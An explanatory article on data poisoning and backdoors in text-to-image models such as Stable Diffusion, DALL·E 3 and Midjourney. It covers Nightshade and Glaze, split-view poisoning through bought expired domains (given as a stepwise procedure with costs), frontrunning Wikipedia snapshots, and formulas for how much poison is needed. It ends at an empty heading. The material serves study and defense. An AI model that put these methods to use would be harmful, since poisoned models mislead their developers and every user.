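# Data poisoning of text-to-image models such as DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion

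## What is a training-time attack on an image generator?

A text-to-image model is a program that generates a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large collection of captioned images. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it draws. In a training-time attack, the attacker influences those weights indirectly by changing the images or captions that the developer will train on. This is commonly called data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses that term for attacks that insert or modify part of the training data, and "model poisoning" for attacks in which someone controls the model's weights directly.

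Stable Diffusion is a family of models from Stability AI with public weights, so anyone can download one and train it further. DALL·E 3 is OpenAI's image generator, built into ChatGPT, and Midjourney is a commercial image service from the company of the same name. Both have private weights. Researchers who want to poison a model and study the damage have to train it themselves, so they use Stable Diffusion or other open models. They can only infer whether their results also hold for DALL·E 3 and Midjourney.

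### From captioned images to a model

Training starts from image-caption pairs. DALL·E 3's pairs came from publicly available and licensed sources, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). On the web, the caption is often the alt-text, a description that browsers display if the image fails to load, and it can be very poor. In OpenAI's paper on DALL·E 3, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues show a photograph of a white bathtub with the alt-text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk".

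Stable Diffusion's main network works on compressed versions of images rather than on their pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind the model, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers and a decoder that turns the grid back into an image. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, one of the settings they tested, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. They did this to reduce computation, since the most powerful diffusion models that worked on raw pixels often took hundreds of GPU days to train. The compressed version is called a latent, and the space of possible latents is a feature space. Because a training image reaches the main network only as a latent, an attacker who can shift an image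 in that space without visibly changing its pixels can change what the network learns from it.

The main network then learns to remove noise. At each training step the software takes the latent $z$ of some image $x$, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to a degree that depends on a randomly chosen time $t$, and has the network predict the noise from the spoiled latent and the caption $y$. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

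$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,t}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\|_2^2\right], \qquad z_t=\alpha_t z+\sigma_t\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the mix of image and noise. The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the text encoder, a language network that turns the caption into vectors. The caption vectors enter the main network through a mechanism known as cross-attention, which works rather like a lookup. In the description of *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, the image features serve as queries and the caption vectors as keys and values, so that each location in the picture can draw on the words relevant to it. With "dog" in the caption, the region where the dog stands comes to depend on that word.

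The formula doesn't measure whether a caption is true. The error falls whenever the caption helps the model predict the noise, so if enough images captioned "dog" show cats, the model learns to associate the word "dog" with cat features. A poisoner can therefore corrupt the model with mislabeled images, without exploiting a software bug.

*A-STAR* (2023), a paper on the attention layers of these models, describes how a trained model generates an image. The model encodes the prompt, starts from pure random noise in the feature space, removes noise over many steps guided by the prompt, and decodes the result into pixels. The model's weights do not change during this process.

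This description fits Stable Diffusion closely. Betker and colleagues report that DALL·E 3 is also a diffusion model that works from encoded text, but their paper omits its training details. Midjourney has published far less, though researchers generally class it as a diffusion model too.

### New models, updates and private copies

Training from scratch means starting with random weights. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of training the first version of Stable Diffusion at $600,000, for 150,000 GPU hours. Because of this expense, developers often choose continued training, which updates an already trained model on newly collected images. Stable Diffusion XL 1.0, for instance, continues from version 0.9. Both methods produce a base model, the general model that the developer releases to everyone.

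Fine-tuning by a user is also further training, but on a far smaller scale, and it affects only the user's own copy. Someone downloads Stable Diffusion and trains it on a handful of images, often to reproduce one subject or one artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that as few as 20 pieces by an artist can be enough, and that fine-tuning took 18 minutes on average on a consumer graphics card. With 20 images, each is a twentieth of the new training data. In a base model's training set, a single image is one among hundreds of millions or billions, and that tiny share was the main reason for thinking that nobody could poison a base model.

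### Cats captioned "dog"

Suppose an attacker wants a future model to draw cats when people ask for dogs. "Dog" is the target concept and "cat" is the destination concept. In the simplest method in the Nightshade paper, the attacker collects captions that mention dogs but not cats, and pictures that show cats and nothing doglike, then pairs each picture with a caption to make a poison sample. The attacker posts the pictures on web pages with the false captions as alt-text, which visitors rarely see, and waits for a developer to scrape the pages.

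During training, genuine dog pictures teach the model to associate the word "dog" with dogs, while the poisoned examples teach it to associate the word with cats. If the poison has the stronger influence, the model produces a cat when given the prompt "a large dog driving a car", an example from Shan and colleagues, or "a dog running in snow". Both prompts are ordinary, and nothing in them reveals the error.

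Dirty-label poison is an ordinary image with a wrong caption. Making it takes little technical skill, but anyone who compares the picture with its caption can spot it. A developer can also undo it without looking for it, by having a captioner (a vision-language model that describes images) write new captions. OpenAI used such captions for 95 percent of DALL·E 3's training mixture.

Clean-label poison has a correct caption. For example, a picture of a dog is captioned as a dog, but the attacker has added a perturbation, a small computed change to the pixels that people hardly notice, which brings the image's features closer to those of cat pictures. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes this kind of poison.

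Some attacks fall in between. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) perturb images so that the developer's captioning model describes them wrongly. The attacker supplies no captions, but mismatched images and captions still enter the training set.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. One of the backdoors in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) makes the model draw a cat instead of a dog when a trigger precedes a sentence such as "A dog runs across the field". Poisoned data is one way to plant a backdoor. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) also lists attacks that tamper with the text encoder, or that edit a few weights in the cross-attention layers without any training data. Those attacks require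 access to the model itself, which a data poisoner doesn't have.

### What the attacker controls

Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of images to the developer's training set, with any pixels and, at first, any captions. The attacker can use an open model such as Stable Diffusion to compute perturbations, but can't change the training code or the finished model. Wu and colleagues assume a similar attacker with consumer-grade graphics cards, who can't set captions directly but has full access to the captioner. They later relax the assumption of full access. Both attackers have less control over training than those in several earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models, which assumed that the attacker could alter the denoising steps or the training loss.

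The assumptions still make the attack easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. An outsider doesn't know which sites a developer will scrape, or when. The Nightshade team expects a large portion of any poison released on the web to go uncollected.

An outsider also lacks access to the encoder of a closed model such as Midjourney's, and it is unclear how much this weakens an attack. Shan and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one model mostly still worked against another. But Wu and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, expect clean-label poison made for one model to have little effect on others.

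### Prompt attacks and Glaze

Prompt attacks happen after training. An attacker words a request to get around the maker's restrictions, which is called a jailbreak, or to reveal instructions the maker meant to hide. NIST classes both as direct prompting attacks, and they require only the ability to send the system requests. They don't change the model's weights, so the next user gets the normal model. Poisoning affects everyone who types a targeted word such as "dog", even if the poisoner never uses the model. It is also slower, because a finished model takes in no new images. Pictures posted today can affect only models trained later.

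Glaze is easier to confuse with the poisoning of a base model because it comes from the same laboratory as Nightshade, also alters pixels, and is technically a form of data poisoning. Its purpose is narrower, which is to protect an individual artist's style from mimicry. An artist runs each picture through Glaze before posting it, and the perturbation moves the picture's style toward another style in the feature space. A mimic who then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on that artist's work gets images in the wrong style, while other people's models are unaffected.

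In practice, the two differ in the share of images that are altered. The Nightshade paper describes Glaze as relying on protection for most of the images in the fine-tuning set. In the Glaze team's own tests, 87.2 percent of the artists surveyed still rated the protection successful when only a quarter of an artist's online work carried it. But a quarter of all the dog pictures in a base model's training set is far more than a poisoner can hope to supply. When Shan and colleagues tried Glaze's method against base models, a successful attack took 800 poison samples, about as many as plain mislabelling required.

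### Who would do it

Artists are the group that already has a poisoning tool. In the Glaze paper's survey of 1,207 participants, 97 percent of artists expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, and many objected above all to scraping without permission or pay. The existing remedies are opt-out lists and do-not-crawl notices on websites, but no one can prove it if a developer ignores them. Ben Zhao, who co-leads the Chicago group, said in Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* that poison could in theory make unlicensed images costly enough to push companies toward paying for rights. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator in the same article, runs every new piece through Nightshade and then Glaze. Large rights holders could do the same, and the Nightshade paper gives the hypothetical example of Disney poisoning its pictures of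 Cinderella. Artists who object to scraping gain even if a developer detects and discards their poisoned pictures, because the pictures then stay out of the training set.

An advertiser would want the poisoning to go unnoticed. Jang and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company blends its new logo into good-quality images, leaves the captions unchanged, and uploads the collection to a site where people share training data. A user who fine-tunes a model on these images and asks for a backpack on a sunny hill gets a good image of one with the logo on it. Because this scenario relies on a user's fine-tuning, it would not by itself put the logo into a base model.

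Propagandists also have reason to stay hidden. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) introduce bias through features that the prompt doesn't specify, so the image is biased but still matches the prompt. They estimate that the attack costs $12 to $18, but this figure doesn't reflect how likely a company like OpenAI would be to train on the images.

A competitor would want to make a rival's generator worse. This motive is a guess based on incentives, without a worked-out scenario like the advertiser's. The attack could also harm the competitor's own model, because poison on the open web can reach every scraper. The competitor would have to keep track of what it planted and filter it out.

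## Where do these generators get their training images, and how could a stranger add one?

Poison on the web can reach a model only if the developer trains on images from the web. Wu and colleagues checked the publications and official documentation of 13 text-to-image models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 to Nvidia's SANA in 2024. They found no concrete information about the training data of three of them: Stable Diffusion XL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX. For nine of the other ten, the developers explicitly mention images collected from the internet. The survey counted a model if even some of its images came from the internet, so it doesn't show how much of the data those images make up. It also leaves out Midjourney.

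Two laws have since pushed developers to publish more about their training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to disclose their training data publicly from January 1, 2026, according to *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that all providers of general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content on an official template. For scraped data, the template requires details of the crawlers (programs that visit web pages and copy their content), the period of collection, and a summary of the top 10 percent of domains, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The domain summary would be the most useful part to a poisoner, because it would show where to post images.

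### What each developer has disclosed

Stable Diffusion's training images are the best documented. Its early versions were trained on billions of captioned web images from collections such as LAION-5B, a public dataset from the non-profit LAION. Less is documented about later versions, and Stable Diffusion XL is one of the three models for which Wu and colleagues found nothing. The European Open Source AI Index lists Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as the latest version, and Stability AI calls it the company's most advanced text-to-image model. AIAL, a Dublin research lab, grades the EU summaries in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. It found 80 summaries and counts another 46 models as lacking one, but neither list includes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large or any other Stability AI model.

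Three illustrators, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI in January 2023, alleging that it had trained Stable Diffusion on their work without permission. The case was still open in May 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*.

OpenAI's current generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, draws on a mix similar to DALL·E 3's public and licensed sources. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists information from the public internet, from partners, and from users, human trainers and researchers, who provide or generate it. It gives no amounts and names no dataset or website. OpenAI's California disclosure, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is even more general and covers all of the company's systems in a single statement. It adds synthetic data to the list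 and gives about 2018 as the start of data collection. OpenAI has also filed EU summaries for its image models. AIAL graded the one for GPT Images 2.0, the previous version, C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names the company's crawler, GPTBot, and reports that the crawled material includes images with their captions and alt-text. Astra outputs text, not pictures, but OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather content for its generative models in general. The crawler may well supply OpenAI's image generator too, though the summary doesn't confirm this.

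Midjourney published two disclosures about its training data in early 2026. *AB2013 Documentation* describes billions of images, texts and audiovisual items from the public web, public repositories, outside suppliers, users and Midjourney's own staff. *Public Summary of Training Content*, the EU document, covers versions 8, 8.1 and 8.2 and reports more than one billion images. In it, Midjourney confirms training on public datasets, licensed collections, private third-party datasets, crawled pages, user interactions and synthetic images.

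Midjourney says much less about which websites it crawls. On the form, it gives the most relevant domains as ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". Instead of naming the crawler, it cites confidential deals, which suggests that an outside company does at least some of the crawling. It says it began collecting data in 2022 and crawling in 2023, but doesn't identify the datasets it started with. AIAL gave the summary a D for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and only Microsoft's Phi-4 ranks lower in its table. *Here are all the artists Midjourney allegedly uses to train its AI* (Waite, 2024) reported on a list of up to 16,000 artists whose work Midjourney allegedly used, after the list became public. This remains an allegation, and a list of artists wouldn't show which websites the pictures came from.

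Midjourney ticks both text and images under user data, so a subscriber might be able to get pictures into the training set without relying on a crawler. The company doesn't explain which images it means, and they could be ones that users generated rather than uploaded.

Wu and colleagues found no documentation for FLUX, but its developer has since published some. Black Forest Labs (2026) says the image collection for FLUX 3 contains over a billion images, mainly from acquired, open, filtered and synthetic datasets, with some made to order. Its *Training Data Disclosure* also mentions paid contractors and usage data. An "open" dataset may still consist of web images, but it is less clear how a stranger's picture would get into this collection than into Midjourney's.

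A stranger couldn't learn from any of these disclosures where to post a picture, but anyone can download the full list of image addresses in LAION's datasets.

### A list of addresses

LAION-5B is a list of roughly five billion web addresses, each with a caption, and contains no images itself (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, 2023). The images at those addresses total several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the compilers of such datasets from distributing the images themselves. A developer who wants to train on LAION-5B downloads the list, then runs a program that visits each address and saves whatever it finds there.

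Time therefore passes between two visits to the same address. LAION collects entry $i$ at time $t_i$, and the developer fetches the image at some later time $t_i'$, perhaps years afterwards. The list hasn't changed in between, but the picture may have. If an attacker replaces it at a time $\hat t_i$ with

$$t_i < \hat t_i < t_i'$$

then the developer gets the attacker's picture along with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the developer see different content at the same address.

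The attacker can't add addresses to the list or edit captions. But the captions are public, so an attacker who wants to corrupt "dog" can pick addresses whose captions mention dogs and put cat pictures there. This dirty-label poison fails if the developer replaces the captions.

### Buying expired domains

An attacker could take over an address by hacking a website, but there is an easier way. Domain names are leases. When the owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what every address under it returns. Carlini and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

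1. Take the public list and extract the domain names.
2. Find the names that no longer exist. The researchers looked up every domain from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups failed.
3. Check which of these a registrar will sell. They excluded names that squatters already owned, since buying those is often slow and expensive.
4. Rank the domains by the number of listed images per dollar and buy from the top.
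5. Serve the poisoned pictures at the old addresses and wait.

The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase will include the new pictures. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each image dataset an attacker could control this way for $1,000.

| Dataset | Images (millions) | Released | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
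|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| MMC4-FF | 375 | 2023 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 353 | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 276 | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
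| CC-3M | 3.3 | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

The first three rows are parts of LAION-5B. In the paper's text, the researchers give a slightly higher range, 0.02 to 0.79 percent, for the ten datasets they started with.

Older collections generally have a larger share of their images on expired domains, since more owners have had time to let their names lapse. But the number of images matters more to an attacker than the share. The share in LAION-2B-en is only 0.01 percent, but that comes to more than 230,000 images, compared with about 190 for the 0.32 percent in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces.

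New datasets are vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, the day it was released, and found that 0.1 percent of its images were already on expired domains, which together could be bought for less than $1,000. Its compilers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains collected first to expire before publication.

The paper's best-known figure is that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 images, for $60 a year.

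Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still downloaded these old lists, without poisoning anything. They bought six expired domains for each of the ten original datasets, returned an error message to every request for an image, and logged the requests. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90 percent of the dataset's images on their domains, and at least half of that address's requests to those domains were for that dataset. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months. The largest lists had fewer complete downloads than the smaller recent ones, because people mostly use the largest lists as a source for subsets such as LAION-Aesthetics.

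A developer who saved the images before the attacker bought the domains is unaffected. Midjourney and OpenAI have not disclosed enough to show whether they ever used LAION, let alone when they downloaded it. The $60 therefore buys control of part of a public dataset that these companies may not use.

The researchers also tested whether an attacker who couldn't control captions could do damage. They picked captions in LAION-400M whose images were on domains that could be bought, replaced 1,000 of those images in a local copy, and trained a model on it. The attack worked 60 percent of the time when the aim was to make the model misclassify a chosen image, and more than 90 percent of the time when the aim was to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter treat a chosen image as unsafe. The model was OpenCLIP, which matches pictures with text but doesn't generate pictures, so these rates don't carry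 over to image generators.

They found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since the dataset's release. They found one in CC-3M, but its new owner was a squatter who had replaced every image with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of its domains, and their latest download was in August 2022.

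### Editing just before a snapshot

Their second attack, frontrunning, needs control for only a few minutes. It works on collections that someone copies on a schedule, such as Wikipedia, their example. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, but volunteers revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, so a malicious edit made at a random time would almost certainly be gone before a developer copied the page. But developers use regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia offers because it forbids crawling the live site.

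The snapshots of the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month and take nearly a day. Several programs work in parallel, each going through its own block of articles in order and at a steady pace. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes live statistics on their progress. From the starting time and the pace of earlier snapshots, an attacker can predict to the minute when a program will reach a given article. If volunteers need time $\Delta$ to revert an edit and the program copies the article at $t_i$, then the edit has to fall within

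$$t_i-\Delta \le \hat t_i \le t_i$$

The volunteers still revert it, but the snapshot keeps the malicious version permanently.

This is a smaller danger for image generators than for language models. Carlini and colleagues name only text collections as training sets that rely on Wikipedia's snapshots. They note that some image lists include many pictures from Wikipedia articles, and that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, may have a similar weakness. But they demonstrated the precise timing only for Wikipedia, and an attacker could time an image swap the same way only if the crawl were just as predictable.

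One simple remedy would be for Wikipedia to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't predict when a given article would be copied. Another would be to hold back recent edits for a while before adding them to a snapshot, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. The researchers notified Wikipedia of the problem.

### Checking that the image is the same

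Carlini and colleagues propose a defense against split-view poisoning in which the compiler of a list publishes a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing even one pixel gives a different code. The developer's download program recomputes the code and discards the image if the two don't match. Buying the domain no longer helps an attacker, who can't in practice make a second picture with the same code.

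But websites often resize, crop and re-encode their images for innocent reasons, and each of these changes the hash. When the researchers downloaded LAION-400M in April 2022, five months after its release, 175 million of its images no longer closely matched the originals. By August the number was 183 million, over 40 percent of the dataset. They compared what the images showed, as described by a neural network, so an exact hash would presumably reject all of these and also files whose bytes had changed with no visible effect. The researchers found nothing malicious among the domains they sampled, and few developers would give up that many images to prevent an attack that nobody has been caught using.

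A perceptual hash is less strict, because it changes little when the picture looks much the same. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter an image while preserving its hash. Such a check seems likely to miss clean-label poison.

Adoption of integrity checks has been mixed. After the researchers contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets, six began to follow their recommendations. The researchers also supplied a patch for img2dataset, the most popular download program, whose signature appeared on 77 percent of the traffic to their domains. But LAION released a version of LAION-5B with hashes that cover only the text of the address and the caption, which leaves the image unprotected. The compilers of the three 2023 datasets in the table published them without hashes, after the first version of the paper came out. FaceScrub and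 PubFig have proper hashes, but nearly all the programs that download them ignore the hashes.

A matching hash proves only that the developer received the same file that the dataset's compiler saw, so a picture that was already poisoned when LAION found it would pass even a perfect check.

### Posting a picture and waiting

An artist who posts pictures altered with Nightshade would hope to get in this way. Unlike someone who buys domains, the artist doesn't need a list of addresses, so the method can work against a private crawl like Midjourney's. The artist can also write the alt-text, whereas a domain buyer has to use the captions already on the list.

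The disadvantage is that they don't know whether anyone will collect the pictures. Midjourney and OpenAI both say that their crawlers respect robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers to stay away, so anyone who wants to poison these companies' models has to let the crawlers in. OpenAI publishes the identifier and internet addresses of its crawler, GPTBot, so a website's owner should be able to find its visits in the site's logs. The owner could then tell that OpenAI fetched a picture, but not that it trained an image generator on it. Midjourney's crawler has no published name to look for.

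The expected number of poisoned pictures that reach training is

$$E[N] = U \times c \times k$$

where $U$ is the number of uploads, $c$ is the share that the developer collects, and $k$ is the share of the collected pictures that it keeps after filtering. Suppose a group of artists uploads 10,000 poisoned pictures. If the developer collects 5 percent of them and keeps 40 percent of those, then

$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.40 = 200$$

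Both shares are assumptions made for this example. The uploads should also be different pictures, because Midjourney removes duplicates and low-quality images, and 10,000 copies of one picture might count as one.

The actual number can be far from the average of 200, depending on where the artists post their pictures. If they spread them over thousands of unrelated sites, the number will probably be close to 200. If they put them all on one site that the developer has a 5 percent chance of crawling, there is a 95 percent chance that none get in, and otherwise about 4,000 do. A poisoner who can't predict the crawl therefore has reason to use many sites.

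Buying domains mainly changes $c$. If a developer downloads the whole of LAION-400M after the purchase, $c$ is close to 1 for every address on those domains. If we again assume that 40 percent are kept, the 40,800 addresses that cost $60 would put about 16,300 pictures into training. Only some of those pictures would have captions that suit the attack. Buying the domains doesn't help if the developer already has its own copy of the images or uses another source.

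Among a billion training images, the artists' 200 pictures would be one in five million. Whether they could have any effect depends on how many genuine pictures of the same concept the developer has collected.

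## Why does a training set of billions of images not protect a model?

Researchers used to express the poison an attacker needed as a percentage of all the training data. For image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, it was typically 5 to 20 percent. By that measure, 200 poisoned pictures among a billion would be harmless. An attack on a generator with 600 million training images would take 30 million to 120 million poison samples, and every picture the developer added would raise the number.

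A text-to-image model learns thousands of concepts from one collection, and very few of the images relate to any one of them. An attacker who wants the model to draw cats when asked for dogs has to outweigh the genuine dog pictures. Pictures of kitchens, bridges and sunsets teach the model little about the word "dog", so adding more of them gives the developer little protection. Measuring poisoned images as a percentage of the whole training set makes more sense for a classifier with ten categories, where each category may account for a tenth of the data.

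Web captions already contain many mistakes, yet models trained on them still learn to draw dogs correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that large networks tolerate a lot of random noise in their labels, but that tiny amounts of deliberate poison can produce an error the attacker chose. This is presumably because random mistakes have nothing in common. One dog picture might be captioned with a shop's address and another with a camera's file name. But the poison samples for "dog" all show cats, so their effects on the weights add up.

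### How rare one concept is

Shan and colleagues call this rarity "concept sparsity". They measured it in two ways in LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-5B with about 600 million image-text pairs. Word frequency is the share of images whose captions contain the word for a concept. Semantic frequency also includes images captioned with related terms. Related terms matter because the text encoder turns words of similar meaning into similar vectors, so a picture captioned "puppy" also teaches the model something about "dog".

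By word, over 92 percent of concepts appear in less than 0.04 percent of the images, which is fewer than 240,000. Words that people often type into image generators are rare too:

| Concept | Word frequency | Semantic frequency |
|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1.69% |
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% |

A concept can seem much easier or harder to attack depending on whether we count the captions that use its word or the captions close to it in meaning. The word "portrait" is about 20 times as common as "alien". Counted by meaning, "portrait" is more than 270 times as common, because many pictures of people have captions that are close in meaning to "portrait" but don't use the word.

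These figures describe one public dataset, whose captions mostly came from web pages. A developer that generates a long caption for every picture would probably name more concepts per image, which would raise word frequencies. A developer can also collect extra pictures of rare things. Neither OpenAI nor Midjourney has published such counts. But a single picture can show only a limited number of things, so most of the thousands of concepts would probably remain rare in any large collection.

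### Wrong captions in small experiments

Shan and colleagues started with dirty-label poison, the simplest kind. They trained a diffusion model from scratch on 1 million image-text pairs and attacked 121 concepts, which had an average of about 2,260 related clean images each. They counted the attack as successful on a generated image if CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, classified the image as something other than the target concept. The success rate was 77 percent with 500 poison samples and 92 percent with 1,000.

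Five hundred samples are 0.05 percent of that training set, a hundredth of the lowest figure in the older rule. But compared with the 2,260 related images, 500 samples are 22 percent and 1,000 are 44 percent. The old percentages look less outdated when applied only to the pictures of one concept, which are a very small part of the data.

The team also tested continued training, updating models that other developers had already trained, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 pairs. In these tests, 1,000 mislabeled images in the update gave a success rate of over 90 percent, even though, by the team's count, such a model had already learned each concept from nearly a million clean images on average.

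This is probably because an update changes the weights using only the images in it. If the update has the same mix as the original data, about 160 of its 100,000 clean images relate to a given concept, and 1,000 poison samples outnumber them six to one. The earlier training still seems to have given some protection. In the model trained from scratch, the attack reached a similar success rate with fewer than half as many poison samples as related clean images.

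Wu and colleagues later ran similar tests on other models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX on 12,500 image-caption pairs, including 125 poison samples for each of 25 concepts. When the poison samples were ordinary pictures with captions changed by hand, CLIP failed to detect the target concept in 85 percent of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 93 percent from Stable Diffusion XL and 100 percent from FLUX, compared with about 9 percent for a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1.

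The team's own perturbed pictures, which fool the captioner, raised the success rate for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 95 percent but made little difference for the other two models. As few as 25 such pictures per concept gave a rate above 60 percent. The researchers suspect that the perturbation increases the training error, so that each picture changes the weights more. They also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 image-text pairs, and the success rate was 97 percent with 500 perturbed pictures per concept.

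In the fine-tuning test, the poison for each concept made up 1 percent of the data, but 25 concepts were attacked at once, so a quarter of all the training pairs were poison. In the run from scratch, 2.5 percent were. These experiments don't reproduce the situation of an outsider with a few hundred pictures, who would face a training set that is otherwise almost entirely clean.

### Two percent of the related images

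For a commercial model, it matters less how often an attack succeeds at one size than how fast the requirement grows with the data. Shan and colleagues varied the amount of clean data related to a concept and found that the poison they needed grew linearly with it. For Nightshade's optimized poison, which is far more potent than a wrong caption, the attack took about 2 percent as many poison samples as there were related clean images. If a training set has $N$ pairs and a share $f$ of them relates to the concept, the number of poison samples is

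$$P = 0.02 \times f \times N$$

A larger training set protects a model to some extent. If the developer doubles the data and keeps the same mix, the attacker needs twice as much poison. But only the $fN$ images related to the targeted concept provide this protection. The attacker needs to poison a share of the whole set equal to $0.02f$, which stays the same at any size and is tiny for most concepts.

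The next table shows the formula's results for 600 million pairs, using the semantic frequencies. Its last column gives the number of related images in an update of 100,000 pairs with the same mix.

| Concept | Related images in 600 million | Poison needed | Share of all data | Related images in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 72,000 | 1,440 | 0.00024% | 12 |
| fantasy | 282,000 | 5,640 | 0.00094% | 47 |
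| dragon | 624,000 | 12,480 | 0.0021% | 104 |
| portrait | 19,680,000 | 393,600 | 0.066% | 3,280 |

The poison counts are extrapolated far beyond the tested range. The team trained its from-scratch model on 1 million pairs, and the table assumes that the same straight line continues to a set 600 times as large. The true counts could be lower if a larger network learns more from each poison sample, or higher if the clean images of a concept become so varied that 2 percent is no longer enough.

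Plain mislabeling would presumably be infeasible in a training set this large, except for the rarest concepts. In the experiment that trained a model from scratch, 1,000 wrong captions amounted to 44 percent of the related images. If that ratio held at 600 million pairs, poisoning "dragon" would take about 276,000 wrong captions.

Optimized poison also has to reach the training set. If 2 percent of uploads end up there, as in the earlier example, artists would have to post 624,000 poisoned dragon images to get 12,480 into the set. That is as many as there are genuine related images. "Alien" would take 72,000 uploads, which is perhaps feasible for a large, organized community of artists, though each upload would need a different picture of an alien. "Portrait" would take almost 20 million.

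The 200 pictures that got through in that example were among a billion. By the same formula, they would be enough to poison a concept with at most 10,000 related images in the whole set. Such a concept is about one-twelfth as common as "alien". The name of a lesser-known illustrator or a minor cartoon character could be that rare.

Sparsity is a disadvantage for someone who buys expired domains. If "dragon" is as common in LAION-400M as in LAION-Aesthetics, only about 20 of the 40,800 image addresses that $60 would buy have the word in their captions. The buyer therefore has to search for domains whose captions suit the attack, or choose a target to suit the domains for sale. Carlini and colleagues did the latter in one test, choosing ten categories that appeared in several of the captions they could control.

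### Small updates

An update of 100,000 pairs looks much more vulnerable. "Dragon" would appear in about 49 captions, so 100 poison samples, which a single artist could make, would outnumber the clean ones two to one. If we include related terms, there would be about 104 clean images, roughly as many as the poison samples.

Equal numbers of poisoned and clean images don't guarantee success, because the model has already learned what dragons look like. The simple mislabeling attack took about 1,000 samples to exceed 90 percent success in an update of this size. Poisoned images are also harder to get into a small update, because a developer who takes 100,000 new images from the entire web is much less likely to pick up any given upload than one who takes a billion. If the images were collected at random, this would roughly cancel out the advantage of attacking a smaller dataset, and a small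 update would be a good target mainly for someone who knows where the developer gets its images.

It is also unclear how often commercial developers make updates this small, since OpenAI's and Midjourney's disclosures don't give the size of individual updates. An update of 100 million pairs would contain about 104,000 images related to dragons, which would far outnumber 100 poison samples.

### A fixed number of documents

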